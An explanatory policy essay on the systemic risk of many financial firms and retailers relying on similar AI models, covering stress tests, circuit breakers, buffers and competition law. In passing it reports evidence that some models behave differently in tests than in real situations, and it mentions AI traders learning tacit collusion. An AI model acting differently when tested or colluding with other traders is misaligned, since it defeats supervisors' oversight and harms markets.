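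These checks can make each bank safer, but they cannot reveal a shared error. Suppose ten equally large banks forecast their loan losses with a typical error of 5%, and their supervisor accepts anything below 6%. All ten pass, and their validation reports look the same whether or not their errors are correlated. But the typical error in the forecast of their combined losses is 1.6% if the errors are independent and 4.5% if they have a correlation of 0.77.

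Every year, EU supervisors have banks apply their internal risk models to the same hypothetical portfolios. This is the nearest thing to a comparison across firms, and supervisors use it mainly to find banks whose risk estimates are unusually low. Banks close to the average attract less attention, which gives banks a mild reason to resemble each other. EU law recognises this danger and says that the corrections supervisors order must not "cause herd behaviour". Supervisors could also use the results to look for estimates that are too similar, but they could not measure error correlation, because hypothetical portfolios produce no actual losses to compare with the estimates.

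### Testing how firms react together

In an ordinary stress test, a supervisor gives each bank a scenario, such as a recession, and checks whether it would survive. In a system-wide test, the supervisor also asks each firm what it would do, then tells the firms the combined effect of their actions. Suppose bond prices fall by 5% and ten funds each plan to sell $1 billion of bonds. Each expects its own sale to make little difference, but their combined $10 billion of sales lowers prices by another 3%. The supervisor then tells the funds that prices have fallen by 8% and asks again what they would do. If they plan to sell another $10 billion, the supervisor has found a feedback loop without knowing anything about the funds' models.

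The Bank has already run a test of this kind with about 50 firms, and Breeden argues that AI makes such work more important. In Project Logos, the Bank, the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements' innovation hub are now running LLM agents in a simulated market to find out which features of the agents' design cause herding. This is the closest that official work on AI has come to testing whether similar systems sell together. However, the project uses the researchers' agents rather than ones that firms have configured with their own data, instructions and risk limits.

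Testing firms' actual agents would be more informative. It would also be easier in one respect than testing people, because a supervisor could run the same agent through a hundred scenarios in a day. The supervisor would have to interpret the results carefully, though. Breeden notes evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real situations, and in Wang and Saxena's experiment a model ignored a fake headline mainly because it recognised a famous hoax. A supervisor would therefore need to test agents on invented crises as well as historical ones, and repeat the tests whenever a supplier updated its model.

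Breeden suggests that such simulations could also explore whether agents' objectives should include public goals. For example, an agent might lose points for selling heavily when few buyers are present. A fund would have little reason to accept this rule voluntarily, since its agent would hold back while competitors sold at better prices. The rule would therefore probably have to cover all funds.

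### Halting trading and limiting forced sales

American exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls by 7% in a day, pause again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. These circuit breakers interrupt the feedback loop, whatever started it, and give buyers time to arrive. They work even if supervisors don't know who is using AI.

In the speech, Breeden also asks whether markets need a similar mechanism to restrict or halt all trading when malfunctioning AI models set off a crash. This is a question for research, and the Bank has not proposed a rule. Halting only AI trading would first require a way to identify AI orders. EU exchanges already require members to label algorithmic orders and specify which algorithm produced them, but the labels distinguish each firm's own programs, so two funds trading with the same language model would have different labels. Halting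 only AI traders could also leave the market short of buyers, as it was in the flash crash of 2010.

Halts can also cause selling. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused share trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after 7%. Once prices had fallen by 5%, anyone who feared being unable to sell later had a reason to sell immediately. The rule closed the market on two of its first four days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading. The authorities then suspended the rule. An AI agent that can predict a halt would have the same reason to sell before it, and could act faster.

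After falling bond prices forced British pension funds to sell government bonds in 2022, the UK authorities told these funds to hold a large enough buffer to withstand a rise of about 2.5 percentage points in yields. That is roughly twice the rise that had forced them to sell. The buffer lowers the loop gain directly. It would work equally well if an AI system had caused the fall in prices, and a supervisor would not have to understand the system. A pause on an exchange would have done little for the funds in 2022, because government bonds trade mostly through dealers and the funds' lenders would still have wanted collateral. In their work for the European Systemic Risk Board, Cecchetti and colleagues also suggest adjusting capital and liquidity requirements, as well as circuit breakers. They add labels that disclose the use of AI and rules that make its suppliers and users bear more of the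 losses. The Board can issue warnings and recommendations but cannot impose any of these measures.

### Whether it is too early to act

There is a good case that the danger is still small. Breeden told the Treasury Committee in April that financial firms had not adopted generative AI or AI agents in a way that threatened the system, and in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. According to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, Hall said in October 2025 that he saw no systemic risk at present and described the Bank's job as monitoring. If the Bank found a problem, it would tend to speak to the firms first and then to regulators. Detailed rules written now might also be outdated by the time they take effect, because firms will have replaced the systems they cover.

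The case for early monitoring is stronger than the case for early regulation. To tell whether AI has made funds trade more alike, supervisors need records of how alike the funds' trading was before, which they cannot collect afterwards. The Bank's survey runs only every two years. Breeden cites an estimate that the length of software task AI can complete was doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would increase 64-fold between surveys. Firms adopt AI more slowly than it improves, but the Bank expects the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly".

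The Treasury Committee accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach and asked it to run AI-specific stress tests with the Financial Conduct Authority. In her letter, Breeden rejects the charge and lists surveys, model principles, simulations and a group of outside experts studying supplier concentration and contagion between markets. She also says that the Bank is building AI scenarios into its wider stress testing. But none of the measures in her letter that already bind firms requires anyone to find out whether different firms' systems would act alike, so the committee is right on that narrower point.

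### When competitors share a tool

Competition law is a natural place to look for a remedy because it covers relations between firms. In the US and the EU, it prohibits agreements between competitors that restrict competition, but choosing the same software is not in itself such an agreement. In August 2025, a US appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software, because the licences did not restrict how the hotels competed.

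Antitrust law applies when a shared tool passes confidential information between competitors. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competing landlords' private data to recommend current rents, and to train its models on such data only when it is at least a year old. The settlement would still allow competing landlords to use the same model.

A hundred retailers that order too much because of the same faulty forecast have broken no competition law, since each decided alone and the mistake costs them money. The law also struggles with the collusion Hall warns about, in which AI traders learn to trade less aggressively without communicating, because there is no agreement for a court to find. Competition law could even obstruct a remedy, because retailers that agreed to take turns ordering would have to reveal their purchasing plans to competitors, which might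 be illegal. A manufacturer that arranged an ordering timetable separately with each retailer would run less legal risk.

### No equivalent for supply chains

No authority appears to monitor whether retailers or manufacturers use similar planning models. Governments monitor supply chains mainly for shortages and for dependence on particular countries or suppliers of goods. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026), the UK government's economy-wide survey, has chapters on how firms use AI, its effects, the barriers to adoption, future plans and trust, but none on firms relying on the same model.

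Part of the reason is that banks had supervisors before they had AI. Lenders to a failing bank may panic and withdraw money from other banks, so governments inspect banks' risks in detail. A toy shop that orders too much normally harms only itself and its suppliers, and no regulator has the power to ask for its forecasts. The case for leaving forecasts unsupervised is weaker for medicines or food, where the same mistake at many firms could leave people without essential goods.

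Official statistics could reveal some of the effect. The US Census Bureau publishes manufacturers' new orders and stocks every month, so economists could check whether orders across an industry have begun to swing more than sales. But they would see the swing only after it had happened, and could not tell whether a shared forecasting error, a promotion or a shortage had caused it. Companies that sell planning software and host it for their customers could do better, because they can compare many firms' forecasts with their later sales. But they would be looking for faults in their own products, and no supervisor requires them to look or to report what they find.
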